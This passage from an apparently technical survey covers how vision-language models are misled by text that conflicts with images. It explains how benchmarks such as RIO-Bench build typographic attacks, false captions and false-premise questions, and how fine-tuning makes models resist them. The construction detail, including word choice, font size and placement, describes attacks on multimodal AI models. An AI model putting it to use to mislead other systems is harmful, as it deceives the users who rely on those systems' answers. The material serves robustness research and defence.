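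Steering changes a model's activations while it writes its answer. Lee and colleagues used calibration examples to find a direction associated with following the text for each input order, then pushed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations along these directions. At the strongest setting, the gap fell from 78 to 60 when the text came first, but went from −39 to −87 when the image came first. The model followed the text more in both cases, which helps or hurts depending on whether the text is right.

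### When training is worth its cost

Training requires access to the weights or a provider that offers fine-tuning. Without either, prompts and image editing are the only options, but they can still help a lot. QuISE raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on attacked pictures from 72.7% to 85.8% using only the model's answers.

Training is also hard to justify where the problem is narrow. If the misleading text comes from captions, a team should first try withholding them until the model has described the picture, and check on its own data that this helps. If users ask only about objects, it doesn't matter if the model can no longer read text in the picture, so even a crude method is enough. Deleting the influential text, for example, gave 0.9 to 2.5 points more accuracy on attacked pictures than QuISE did.

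The case for training is strongest when users ask both kinds of question about the same pictures and need quick answers. Waseda and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA in 2.5 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and the trained model needs no extra calls. Suppose that describe-then-answer adds half a second per question on the same GPU. The added time will reach 2.5 hours after 18,000 questions, which a busy application may receive in a day. Training also requires making the data and testing the result, but a team does this work once per model, while the longer prompt adds time to every question.

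With describe-then-answer prompting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 76.1% on RIO-Bench's attacked object questions. A fine-tuned model should easily beat that while keeping its accuracy on clean text questions near the original 84.6%.

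## Making the conflict images and their labels

Training a model on object questions and text questions about the same picture requires photographs for which the right answers to both are known. RIO-Bench has the best worked-out method. Waseda and colleagues started from TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. Its photographs come from Open Images, a large collection that also lists the objects in each picture, so each photograph has both a text question with known answers and a list of objects. TextVQA often has several questions per photograph, and they kept one for each, which left 21,953 photographs for training and 3,166 for testing.

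### Choosing the true object and a wrong label

Labels in Open Images overlap, so a photograph of a cat may carry both "animal" and "cat". Waseda and colleagues first drop any label that is a broader category of another label on the same picture. They then favour labels at least three levels down in the class hierarchy, and use CLIP to choose the one that best matches the photograph. CLIP is unreliable on pictures that contain writing, but here it only ranks labels the photograph already has, so a visible word can only affect which of those labels becomes the right answer.

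The wrong labels come from the same hierarchy. The program excludes the true labels and all their subtypes, then draws one label that shares a parent with the true object (hard), one that shares a grandparent (medium) and one from further away (easy). For a cat, these might be a dog, a horse and a car. These three labels and the true label are the four options in the multiple-choice question.

The program also adds one of the three wrong labels to the picture as a word. The options stay the same whichever word it adds, so comparing the three levels shows the effect of the word alone. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 71.5% with the easy words, 68.2% with the medium ones and 58.0% with the hard ones. The hard words, which are closest to the correct label, are thus the most misleading, and the training mixture that combines object and text questions uses only these.

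The program writes the word in DejaVu Sans at 24 to 32 pixels, in one of eight bright colours and at a random position. TextVQA supplies boxes around the text that text-recognition software found in each photograph. If the new word would overlap one of these boxes, the program tries another position, up to 100 times. It does not check for overlap with the object, so the word may overlap it.

With a fixed letter size, some added words may be too small for the model to read. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a picture 1,000 pixels wide to 336 pixels, which reduces 24-to-32-pixel type to about 8 to 11 pixels, less than the height of one patch. The model would learn little about resisting text from examples with unreadable text. Scaling the type with the picture would be safer.

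### Choosing and placing a word for a text question

Text questions don't come with a list of wrong answers, so Waseda and colleagues gave Llama-3 each question and its accepted answers and had it write the misleading words. They prompted it for one to three words, with examples such as "11:00" when the correct time is 1:30.

The new words must not cover or blend into the text the user wants read, so the program must find that text first. It looks for the answer among the recognized words, then for a close match, then for single keywords. For yes/no questions, it searches for words from the question instead. If every search fails, it uses the largest text in the picture and records this in the item's metadata, so a builder can remove such items.

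The program then lays a 7-by-7 grid over the picture and computes a distance for each cell in which it could put the new words:

$$d = \frac{\min_{a,b} \lVert a-b \rVert}{\text{image diagonal}}.$$

Here $a$ is any corner of the box around the new words, and $b$ is any corner of the box around the text to be read. If the boxes overlap, $d$ is zero. A 1,000 by 750 pixel picture has a diagonal of $\sqrt{1000^2 + 750^2} = 1250$ pixels, so a gap of 250 pixels between the nearest corners gives $d = 250/1250 = 0.2$.

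Finally, the program sorts the 49 cells by distance and splits them into thirds. The farthest third provides the easy placements and the middle third the hard ones. Waseda and colleagues discard the nearest third because placements there often produce questions that even a person can't answer with confidence. If "Go" appears directly under "Stop", for example, it could pass for the second line of the sign.

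The thirds depend on the picture, so the same distance can count as different levels of difficulty. Suppose the new words and the text to be read each fill about one grid cell of the 1,000-by-750 picture. A gap of 250 pixels then falls in the middle third if the text is in the centre, but in the nearest third if it is in a corner.

Measuring between corners also causes errors with wide signs. Suppose a banner is 600 pixels wide and the program centers a 100-pixel-wide word 20 pixels below it. The nearest corners are about 250 pixels apart, so $d$ is again 0.2, even though the word almost touches the banner. Measuring the gap between the edges of the boxes would avoid this.

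### One photograph in all its versions

Suppose a photograph shows a computer monitor with the name "iMac" on it. The first four rows of this table come from RIO-Bench's recipe. The last row is a control with a truthful label, which the recipe doesn't include.

| Question | Added word | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which object is present? | none | computer monitor |
| Which object is present? | "Remote Control" | computer monitor |
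| What name is on the computer? | none | iMac |
| What name is on the computer? | "dell" | iMac |
| Which object is present? | "Computer monitor" | computer monitor |

The full set has eleven items per photograph. Eight are object questions, which come in two formats, each with either no added word or a word from one of the three levels. The other three are text questions, one with no added word and one at each of two distances.

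The truthful-label control is needed because the added word is wrong in every attacked item, so on multiple-choice questions a model can rule out the option that matches it without looking at the object. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have learned to do this. After training on the mixture of object and text questions, it scored 99.2% with the hardest wrong labels and 98.0% with no added word. The difference is small, but a misleading word should not help at all. A model that has learned to reject the written option will get the truthful-label control wrong.

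The control would be easy to add because RIO-Bench saves the position and random seed of every added word. A program could use them to write the true label in the same place and style.

If the training data also includes truthful labels, their share affects what the model learns. With four options, a model that guesses scores 25%. If the added word were right half the time, a model could score 50% by always following it, so training would encourage it to rely on the word instead of the picture. If the added word is right one time in four, a model scores 25% whether it always follows the word or rules it out and guesses among the other three options, so it has to use the picture to do better.

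Pan and colleagues made a similar addition for side text. They took an existing set of 2,000 image–text conflicts and wrote extra passages that support the image's answer.

### Side text, false premises and missing evidence

Conflicts can also come from text that accompanies the image, rather than words pasted into it. To create misleading text of this kind, Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4o an image, a question and the right answer, and had it write two descriptions. The matching description is enough to answer correctly without the image, and the corrupted one leads to a different answer. For a pizza topped with green pepper, the matching description mentions "green pepper slices" and the corrupted one mentions "green broccoli florets". They told GPT-4o to use similar sentence structure in both, which makes it harder for a model to spot the false description by its style. A third version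 uses an irrelevant passage chosen at random from Wikipedia, which for the pizza is a long paragraph about a Kentucky lawyer's education.

Deng and colleagues then checked the descriptions by asking models the questions without the pictures. On everyday photographs, GPT-4o scored 90.1% with the matching text, 17.6% with the corrupted text and 18.7% with the irrelevant text. The corrupted-text score would be close to zero if those descriptions always led to a wrong answer. Some corrupted descriptions may leave the right answer open, or their "wrong" answer may match one of the dataset's accepted alternatives. Anyone building a similar dataset can run the same check on each item and drop those that fail.

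Their training set has only 1,000 examples, split equally among questions with matching, corrupted and irrelevant text, ordinary questions about pictures, and text-only data.

Creating a false premise requires changing the question instead. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds a dataset called MMMC from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with lists of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. GPT-4o mini picks an object, attribute or relation in an existing question and replaces it with one that doesn't fit the picture. For example, a photograph of a hummingbird is paired with "How many fins does the fish have?", and the target answer is that the image contains no fish or fins.

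GPT-4o mini also wrote the target answers, without access to the photograph. It received the altered question, the original question and answer, and a statement of what the photograph contains. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because a model given the photograph might accept the false premise. Human annotators then checked that the language was fluent, the conflict was real and the answer was right. This produced 20,000 items, 18,000 for training and 2,000 for testing.

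The human check matters most for attributes and relations. The published prompt for replacing an object lists other objects that the model must not use, but the prompts for attributes and relations have no such list. If the model changes "the orange trolley" to "the blue trolley", a second trolley in the picture might be blue.

Every MMMC question has a false premise, so a model could do well by objecting to every question. The original Visual Genome questions would be natural controls, since they are about the same pictures and already have answers.

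XMC, which Jiang and colleagues made to train CARGO-VL, adds cases in which the model should abstain. It draws on TextVQA and on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and presents each question in four versions:

| Version | Image | Side text | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | right | right | answer |
| Image correct | right | wrong | same answer |
| Text correct | wrong | right | same answer |
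| Both wrong | wrong | wrong | abstain |

The recipe makes the text wrong by substituting an answer of the same type, such as 2020 for 2019, and makes the image wrong by swapping in another picture from the same pool. The program keeps a question only if all four versions exist and their recorded answers fit the pattern, because the training method scores the four together. The training set has 627 of these bundles, or 2,508 items. Only 233 bundles are new, and the other 394 come from CMC-Bench, an existing set of image–text conflicts.

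For the both-wrong version, Jiang and colleagues require the answers recorded for the image and the text to agree. If this means that both sources give the same wrong year, the input looks just like an aligned one, and the model cannot detect that it should abstain. The replacement image and text should instead visibly fail to answer the question, for example by being about a different event.

### Does printed lettering stand in for handwriting?

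Computer-generated lettering is cheap, but misleading words in the world may be handwritten, painted or printed on curved surfaces. *SCAM* offers the most direct comparison. Westerhoff and colleagues made two further versions of their 1,162 sticky-note photographs. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note. In the other, they put the same word back in a standard font, Roboto, matching the colour of the original ink. These are some of the accuracies in per cent, where the CLIP model is the encoder used in LLaVA:

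| Model | No word | Handwritten | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

Digital and handwritten words had similar effects on most of these assistants, though Gemma 3 12B did much worse with handwriting. Across 99 CLIP-type models, digital words lowered accuracy by an average of 36 points, compared with 26 for handwriting. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks "closely resemble real-world (handwritten) attacks, validating their use in research".

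That holds better for average accuracy than for individual photographs. The handwritten word misled the average assistant on 325 photographs. The digital word misled it on only 201 of those, or 62%, and on another 96 where the handwriting had failed. For the CLIP-type models that did well on the clean photographs, the digital word succeeded on 95% of the photographs where the handwriting had. Some of the mismatch among assistants may be due to chance, because the order of the two answer options varied at random. Even so, training on digital words alone probably leaves out some of the pictures on which handwriting misleads an assistant.

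The comparison also tests only the style of the letters, because both versions put the word on a real sticky note in the scene, at the same place and in the same colour. RIO-Bench overlays its words on the photograph, with no surface beneath them and no change in lighting, so *SCAM* can't show that training on them will carry over to real notes and signs.

Image-editing models can make more realistic examples. Liu and colleagues describe a test set, ImageNet-100-Text-D, in which such a model inserts words as neon signs, street signs, billboards and engraved plates. An editing model may alter the object or misspell the word, so the builder has to check the results again. A sensible compromise would be to use plain overlays in many fonts, sizes and colours for most of the training set and edited scenes for a smaller part. Size also matters, because accuracy in *SCAM* fell as the sticky note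 took up more of the picture.

### Ambiguous items and wrong labels

Some generated questions have more than one reasonable answer. For example, if the TextVQA question is "What does the text say?" and the program adds "dell" to a photograph that already shows "iMac", then "dell" is not clearly wrong, even if the two words are far apart. Questions like this should be dropped or reworded to name the object the text is on, such as the sign or the computer.

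Object questions can also have two right answers. RIO-Bench draws its wrong options from classes missing from the photograph's label list, but the list can omit visible objects. If a keyboard beside the monitor has no label, "keyboard" may appear as a wrong option. This is probably uncommon, since several models reach about 98% on the clean multiple-choice questions after training.

A harder example from MMMC is the question "What is growing inside of the shed?" The target answer is that the image doesn't show anything growing there. GPT-4o replied that it couldn't determine this from the image. If the inside of the shed isn't visible, that reply is reasonable, because the image leaves the question open rather than contradicting it. Training on such an item as a false premise would teach the model to deny things just because it can't see them.

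*MMPCBench* requires a contradiction to concern something needed for the solution. This rule also helps here because it excludes altered details that don't affect the answer.

Automatic recipes still need some human checking. If a person examines 300 randomly chosen items and finds no bad ones, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the check turns up several bad items, they often share a cause, such as one type of question or one step of the program, which the builder can fix for the whole set.

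### Keeping test pictures out of the training set

RIO-Bench makes eleven items from each photograph. Splitting these items at random would put nearly every test photograph in the training set too, and a model could then answer from what it memorized about the scene. The photographs therefore have to be split before the variants are made. RIO-Bench does this by keeping TextVQA's division into training and validation photographs.

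XMC's training and test data still partly overlap. Jiang and colleagues test their model mainly on a held-out part of CMC-Bench, which also supplied 394 of the training bundles. They found no shared question identifiers between training and this test, but they did find two identical question texts and 91 shared image files. They regard the shared images as reuse of a common pool rather than leakage of test items. However, a model that has trained on a picture may interpret it more easily at test time, which could inflate its score when the image is the right source.

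They also excluded one type of conflict, about how specific an answer is, from the training set, and they found no overlap between that set and a second benchmark, Modality-Bias. Results on the excluded type or on Modality-Bias are better evidence that a model has learned something general, and so are results on fonts and question templates that never appeared in training.

### What it costs

Making all of RIO-Bench took about three hours on one H100. Generating misleading words for the 25,119 photographs with Llama-3 took about two hours, or 0.3 seconds per photograph, and ranking the object labels with CLIP took 10 minutes. Drawing the words onto the photographs is fast on an ordinary processor.

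A team that only wants to train a model could generate less data. The recipe produces 241,483 training items, but Waseda and colleagues trained on 16,000 of them, half of which were text questions. At the same speed, Llama-3 would write 8,000 misleading words in about 40 minutes.

Human checking can take far longer than generation. If an annotator needed 30 seconds for each of MMMC's 20,000 items, checking them all would take 167 hours. Recipes like RIO-Bench's for in-image text avoid most of this work, because the answers come from existing annotations and a small sample is enough to check the program. Having a person read each item is harder to avoid for false premises, where a language model writes both the question and the answer.

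## Supervised fine-tuning on conflict examples

Fine-tuning a model on images that contain misleading text can almost stop it from following such text when the user asks about an object. Whether the model can still read text in images afterwards depends on the other questions in the training set. Waseda and colleagues tested this by training six assistants on two sets of 16,000 RIO-Bench examples.

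### Two training sets for in-image text

The object-only set has object questions about pictures with a false label added. Half the questions are multiple-choice and half are open-ended. The mixed set has 8,000 object questions of this kind and 8,000 text questions about pictures with a misleading phrase added. For the monitor, the mixed set might include the object question with "Remote Control" added to the picture and the text question with "dell" added. The model gets no instruction about when to read, so it has to learn this from the questions.

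The rest of the training was the same for both sets. Waseda and colleagues added rank-16 LoRA matrices to both the vision encoder and the language model. They made one pass over the data with a learning rate that gradually decayed from 0.0001. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this took at most 1,000 weight updates, since each update used at least 16 examples.

The table shows accuracy in per cent before training, after object-only training and after mixed training. The object questions are multiple-choice, and the scores on attacked questions are averages across difficulty levels.

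| Model | Attacked object questions | Clean text questions | Attacked text questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7 / 98.1 / 97.9 | 49.5 / 30.3 / 53.3 | 45.1 / 22.6 / 53.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.3 / 97.6 / 97.0 | 54.5 / 15.3 / 53.2 | 49.7 / 12.0 / 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.9 / 99.0 / 98.5 | 84.6 / 80.9 / 84.3 | 78.1 / 72.8 / 85.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4 / 98.7 / 98.7 | 84.0 / 68.5 / 84.1 | 78.9 / 60.9 / 85.1 |
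| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 59.2 / 98.8 / 98.6 | 65.5 / 58.5 / 81.3 | 56.2 / 44.4 / 81.7 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 51.3 / 94.9 / 93.3 | 72.3 / 35.4 / 68.9 | 66.3 / 28.3 / 66.5 |

Both sets raised every model above 93% on attacked object questions. The two results never differ by more than 1.6 points, so replacing half of the object questions with text questions, as the mixed set does, barely reduced robustness.

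Object-only training made all six models worse at reading, lowering their accuracy on clean text questions by 4 to 39 points, while mixed training never lowered it by more than 3.4 points. The size of the loss from object-only training is hard to predict. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only 3.7 points, but its successor, Qwen3-VL-8B, lost 15.5, so a team that tested only the older model might decide that object-only training was nearly harmless.

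### Why object-only training damages reading

Waseda and colleagues conclude that object-only training teaches a model to ignore text. The model may instead have learned to name objects whatever the user asks, because it trained on 16,000 examples in which every question follows one of two templates and every target is an option letter or the names of objects.

When asked about the name on the computer, LLaVA answered "computer monitor", which fits this second explanation rather well. A model that understood the question but couldn't use the writing would more likely guess a brand or say that it couldn't tell.

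Waseda and colleagues also measured how strongly the end of the question attended to each patch of this picture in LLaVA-1.5-7B, then divided by the same measure for a general request to describe the picture. The model with object-only training attended to both "iMac" and "dell" before giving its answer. This is one picture, and attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but the result suggests that information about the words still reached the language model.

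Training on the same object questions with no words added to the pictures would help separate the two explanations. If reading accuracy fell just as much, the narrow set of questions would be the cause, and more varied questions might prevent the drop. If it did not fall, the misleading words would be the cause, and the training set would need examples whose answers depend on text in the picture.

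### How good the scores really are

The multiple-choice scores are close to the maximum, but the models may be getting some answers right by ruling out the option that matches the added label. After mixed training, four of the six models scored higher with the hardest false labels than with no added label, as one would expect if they used that shortcut. SmolVLM-2B, the smallest model, scored lower with the hardest labels (92.2%) than with none (96.0%).

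Open-ended questions offer no options to rule out, and training helped there too. For these, Waseda and colleagues compare the answer with the names of all the object classes in Open Images and take the five closest:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{1}[\text{a true object is among the five}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{the added word is among the five}].$$

With the hardest labels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score rose from 14.0 to 44.2 after mixed training, compared with 61.5 on clean pictures. Much of the remaining gap may come from the measure, which can give a correct answer zero. For example, if the picture shows a cat, the added word is "dog" and the model correctly answers "cat", the answer scores $1 - 1 = 0$ when "dog" is one of the five class names closest to "cat". With the easiest labels, which are much less similar to the true object, the trained model scored 59.3, almost as high as on clean pictures.

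On the text questions, both Qwen models and Llama scored slightly higher after mixed training when the picture contained a misleading phrase than when it didn't. Clean pictures may have become slightly unfamiliar, because every picture in the mixed set has added words. The phrase could also reveal the type of answer, as when an added "11:00" leads the model to look for a time. Including some clean pictures in the training set would be an easy way to test the first explanation.

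### The missing control

The text questions in both the mixed set and the benchmark come from TextVQA, so mixed training gives the model 8,000 examples of the kind of question it will be tested on, with similar photographs and the same style of short answer. Some of the model's success may come from this practice.

Llama-3.2-Vision-11B's improvement from 65.5% to 81.3% on clean text questions looks like an effect of this sort. TextVQA gives full credit only when an answer matches those of at least three of ten human annotators, so "The sign says stop" can score zero when the annotators wrote "stop". It seems more likely that Llama learned to answer in the expected form than that it became so much better at reading after a single pass over 8,000 questions.

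General practice with TextVQA can't explain all of the improvement, though. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose by 7.2 points on attacked text questions but fell by 0.3 points on clean ones, and general practice should have helped with both. The model probably learned something specific about the added phrases. It also kept nearly all of its accuracy on outside sets of diagrams, charts and documents.

The experiment lacks a third training set, with 8,000 attacked object questions and 8,000 ordinary reading questions about unaltered pictures. If this set preserved reading equally well, ordinary reading data would be enough for that purpose, and misleading phrases would be needed only to make the model robust on text questions. Taking the reading questions from receipts and forms instead of TextVQA would also be useful. If the model still did well on TextVQA, practice on the same kind of question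 could not explain its score.

The two existing sets also have a smaller difference: the mixed set uses only the hardest false labels, whereas Waseda and colleagues describe the object-only examples simply as a sample of the attacked object questions. This probably matters little, because the object scores are so close.

### How much data, and which weights

Waseda and colleagues varied the amount of mixed data for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Accuracy on both object and text questions rose with more examples and levelled off by about 16,000. The test items come from the same recipe as the training items, so this shows how many examples the model needs to learn that recipe. More varied data, with handwriting or other kinds of question, might keep helping well beyond that point.

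They also tried training only part of the model on the mixed set. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Part trained | Attacked object questions | Clean text questions | Attacked text questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 73.7 | 49.5 | 45.1 |
| | vision encoder | 83.8 | 41.7 | 38.4 |
| | language model | 97.8 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| | both | 97.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 65.9 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
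| | vision encoder | 62.3 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| | language model | 98.5 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| | both | 98.5 | 84.3 | 85.3 |

Training the language model alone gives the same robustness on object questions as training it together with the vision encoder, and lowers scores on text questions by at most about three points. Training only LLaVA's encoder made the model worse at reading, even though half of the examples rewarded reading. The encoder can't take the question into account, so at best it can learn a compromise between object questions and text questions.

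The Qwen result is harder to interpret. Encoder training left both text scores unchanged to the decimal, so the added matrices may have had very little effect on the model. If so, the run is a weak test of what an encoder could learn with, for example, a higher learning rate.

### A thousand examples for side text

For false captions and descriptions, the training set can be much smaller. Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on their 1,000-example mixture of text-only data and picture questions with correct, false, irrelevant or no added text. They used LoRA and made three passes over the data. The test questions are about everyday photographs from VQAv2, the same dataset that supplied the training questions, although Deng and colleagues kept the two sets separate. These are accuracies in per cent:

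| Model | No added text | Correct text | False text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, before | 79.5 | 92.3 | 28.7 | 79.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, after | 77.5 | 87.6 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before | 85.5 | 92.8 | 50.8 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, after | 84.2 | 87.0 | 82.7 | 84.0 |

Compared with giving no description, giving a false one lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score by 35 points before fine-tuning and 1.5 points after. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the drop shrank from 51 points to 6.

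But both models also became worse at using correct descriptions. The accuracy gain from a correct description fell from 7.3 points to 2.8 for Qwen and from 12.9 points to 10.1 for LLaVA.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the text is wrong. Suppose that a share $f$ of the descriptions is false and the rest are correct. For Qwen, training improves overall accuracy when

$$87.0(1-f) + 82.7f > 92.8(1-f) + 50.8f,$$

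which holds when $f$ is above about 15%. For LLaVA the threshold is about 10%. If only 5% of the descriptions were false, the original Qwen model would answer 90.7% of the questions correctly and the trained one 86.8%.

This calculation somewhat understates the benefit of training, because the correct descriptions in this test always contain the answer. Captions in real applications often don't, so there is less benefit to lose. Errors caused by a planted description may also be more harmful than ordinary ones. Still, this recipe may be a poor choice for a team whose captions are nearly always right. Deng and colleagues report that Qwen's summary score rises from 75.8% to 84.6%, but that score gives equal weight to correct, false and irrelevant text, which assumes that a third of all descriptions are false.

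### Can the trained model tell true text from false?

The text preference ratio measures how often a model chooses the text's answer when its answer from the text differs from its answer from the image. Before training, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's ratio was about 86%, whether the description was correct or false. After training, it was 60% when the description was correct and 20% when it was false.

However, the model may not be checking the description against the picture. It would produce the same gap if it followed the text only when its reading of the picture was uncertain. When the description is correct, the questions that count towards the ratio are mostly ones the model gets wrong from the picture alone, so its reading is probably uncertain. When the description is false, they include many questions that the picture answers clearly. Relying on the text only in uncertain cases is sensible, but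 it gives no protection against a false description of something small or blurred.

Comparing the ratio before and after training can also mislead. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio for correct text rose from 13% to 37%, even though correct text improved its accuracy less after training than before. Deng and colleagues compare answers by exact match, so an answer that matched neither source before training can match the text afterward just because its wording changed.

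### Why the mixture needs text without pictures

If the description in the question about the green vegetable on the pizza is correct, the picture also shows that the vegetable is pepper. If the description is false or irrelevant, the model should disregard it, and an ordinary question has no description. A model that recognizes images well could therefore answer all four types correctly without reading a description. Only the examples without a picture require the model to get its answer from text.

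Deng and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-NeXT-7B by changing the share of text-only data while keeping the total number of examples the same. Without text-only data, the model tended to reject descriptions whether or not they were helpful. Text-only examples therefore serve much the same purpose as the text questions in the RIO-Bench mixture, which penalize a model for ignoring all writing.

Text-only examples don't fully prevent the loss, as Qwen's smaller benefit from correct text shows. It might be better to add questions where the picture is relevant but only the description settles the answer. The jar of white powder labelled "sugar" is a similar case, except that the text is inside the image. Such examples would require a model to use text alongside a picture, which text-only data never does.

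As Deng and colleagues increased the amount of training data, the models became more selective. Their text preference ratio fell from 58% to 25% for false descriptions but stayed fairly steady for correct ones.

### Is too much text in training the cause?

Deng and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for text dominance, which is that assistants learn from far more text than image data. Suppose the training data consist of $N$ text-only examples and $M$ multimodal ones, and let $L_{\text{txt}}$ and $L_{\text{mul}}$ be the expected losses on the two kinds. Training on all the data together then minimizes, approximately,

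$$L_{\text{pool}}(\theta) = \frac{N}{N+M}L_{\text{txt}}(\theta) + \frac{M}{N+M}L_{\text{mul}}(\theta).$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest possible difference between $L_{\text{txt}}$ and $L_{\text{mul}}$ for any allowed setting of the weights. The pooled loss can then differ from the multimodal loss by at most $\frac{N}{N+M}\varepsilon$, and from the text loss by at most $\frac{M}{N+M}\varepsilon$. Because the trained weights $\hat\theta$ minimize the pooled loss, it follows that

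$$L_{\text{mul}}(\hat\theta) \lesssim \min_\theta L_{\text{mul}}(\theta) + \frac{N}{N+M}\varepsilon, \qquad L_{\text{txt}}(\hat\theta) \lesssim \min_\theta L_{\text{txt}}(\theta) + \frac{M}{N+M}\varepsilon,$$

leaving out constant factors and a term that shrinks as the total amount of data grows. With 99 text examples for every multimodal one, the extra term is $0.99\varepsilon$ for multimodal inputs and $0.01\varepsilon$ for text. The theorem therefore guarantees nearly the best possible performance on text and very little on multimodal inputs.

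These are upper bounds, so the actual multimodal loss could be far lower even when the guarantee is weak. The theorem also doesn't cover conflicts between text and picture. $L_{\text{txt}}$ is the loss on inputs without a picture, so even a high multimodal loss wouldn't imply that the model tends to give the text's answer when a picture contradicts it.

The assumption that training pools all the data is also a problem, because developers usually train the language model first and add images later, and the order affects what the model learns. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, for example, adding 1,000 examples hardly changed the ratio of text to multimodal data in either model's training, yet the models mostly stopped following false descriptions. Deng and colleagues say only that the imbalance may be a cause, which is all the theorem supports.

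Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, look for the cause in how a model answers a particular question. In one example, a picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach, and the model must complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach". From the text alone, a model may answer "volleyball". Fang and colleagues compared cases where the picture corrected such an answer with cases where the answer stayed the same.

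They then asked separate yes/no questions about the pictures. In the uncorrected cases, four models still recognized the right activity 64% to 93% of the time, but they ruled out the misleading alternative, such as women playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time. In the corrected cases, they ruled it out 53% to 61% of the time. The right answer to questions about the misleading alternative was always "no", so a general tendency to say "yes" may explain part of the low scores.

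RIO-Bench's false labels name objects that should be absent from the picture, so a model can reject a label just by finding no such object. Training data could also include a kind of example that RIO-Bench lacks, false captions that name something in the picture but give it the wrong role. To reject these, the model would have to check who is doing what. Fang and colleagues also find that simple conflicts fool larger models less, which is another reason to include harder ones. They warn that suppressing the influence of language may make a model lose some of its knowledge.

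### Teaching a model to use what it already sees

False descriptions are still a problem for recent models. In *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), every model tested was less accurate when given descriptions that conflicted with the picture, and Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell by 41%. In the same study, 13 models were asked separately whether the false claim was true of the picture. They rejected it 85% of the time, but made errors on 32% of the tasks in which it appeared as a description.

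On items where a model had rejected the claim when asked directly, it still got 28% of the tasks wrong. Telling the model to put the image first reduced this to 20%. On items where it had not rejected the claim, the error rate was about 59% with or without the instruction.

These figures may help explain why 1,000 examples have such a large effect. In most cases the model can already detect that the description is false, so fine-tuning only has to teach it to use that information in its answer. The figures also suggest that if a model can't make out the relevant detail in the picture, training it to rely more on the picture is unlikely to produce the right answer.

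### Newer training mixtures

Later work has mostly kept mixing conflicts with examples that require text, but changed the loss or how it applies the update. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2025) train on three kinds of data: questions that need only the picture, questions that need only the text, and ordinary questions about pictures. They also include a version of each picture-only question with unrelated facts or a misleading description in front, and a version of each text-only question with an irrelevant or blank picture.

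They also add noise to the model's internal representation of the input. If $Z$ contains the vectors for all image and text tokens, they look for the noise

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(Z + \delta \odot M\big),$$

where $M$ is 1 for tokens from the source that the question doesn't need and 0 for all others, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the noise. This finds the small disturbance to the irrelevant source that does the most damage, and training then teaches the model to answer correctly despite it. A further term penalizes any difference between the model's answer probabilities for the original and altered versions of an example. Cai and colleagues report better robustness across several model families and sizes, along with better performance on standard multimodal tests.

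The method requires the dataset builder to know in advance which source is irrelevant. That is easy for a question about an object's shape, but not for one about what is in the jar of white powder, where the label is the best evidence. If a builder marked the label as irrelevant because the question is about an object, training would teach the model to give the same answer regardless of the label.

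Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MoGround*, study a milder problem, in which the caption is true but doesn't answer the question. For example, a caption explains that a painting depicts the abduction of Helen, but the question is about the colour of a flag on the mast. They call a model distracted when it answers correctly from the picture alone but incorrectly when the caption is added.

To make sure that the caption was irrelevant, they had a strong model answer each generated question from the picture alone, from the caption alone and from both. They kept a picture question only if the model was right with the picture alone and with both, but wrong with the caption alone. They applied a similar rule to questions about the caption. This check removed about three-quarters of the candidates, which suggests that language models often fail to write a question of the intended kind.

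For training, they either dropped the captions of picture questions or replaced them with false ones that changed only the detail being asked about. For questions about the caption, they kept both the caption and the picture, and penalized the model for moving far from the original model's answers. They added LoRA matrices only to the language model, then scaled the resulting update by a strength $w$, much as in the weight patching of CLIP, with $w = 1$ giving the fully fine-tuned model. Distraction was lowest with $w$ between 0.5 and 0.75 and rose again at higher values, while general accuracy kept falling. They chose $w = 0.5$. Trying several values takes little compute because changing $w$ requires no further training.

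After fine-tuning, the average share of distracted answers across seven open models fell from 7.6% to 3.7% on new questions like those in training, and from 27.4% to 13.6% on a harder set with captions written by a person. Accuracy on four general multimodal tests fell by 0.1 points. Results varied a lot between models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's distraction fell by 65% on questions like those in training but by only 4% on the harder set, so it may have learned mainly to handle the style of the generated questions.

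On questions from existing benchmarks, average distraction fell from 2.6% to 1.9%. Some of the measured distraction also has little to do with the caption's meaning. Before training, meaningless filler of the same length changed 3.6% of the models' correct answers, while the real captions changed 7.8%.

Zhou and colleagues also found that distraction depends closely on how well a model can answer from the relevant source alone. Across models and types of picture, they fitted the line

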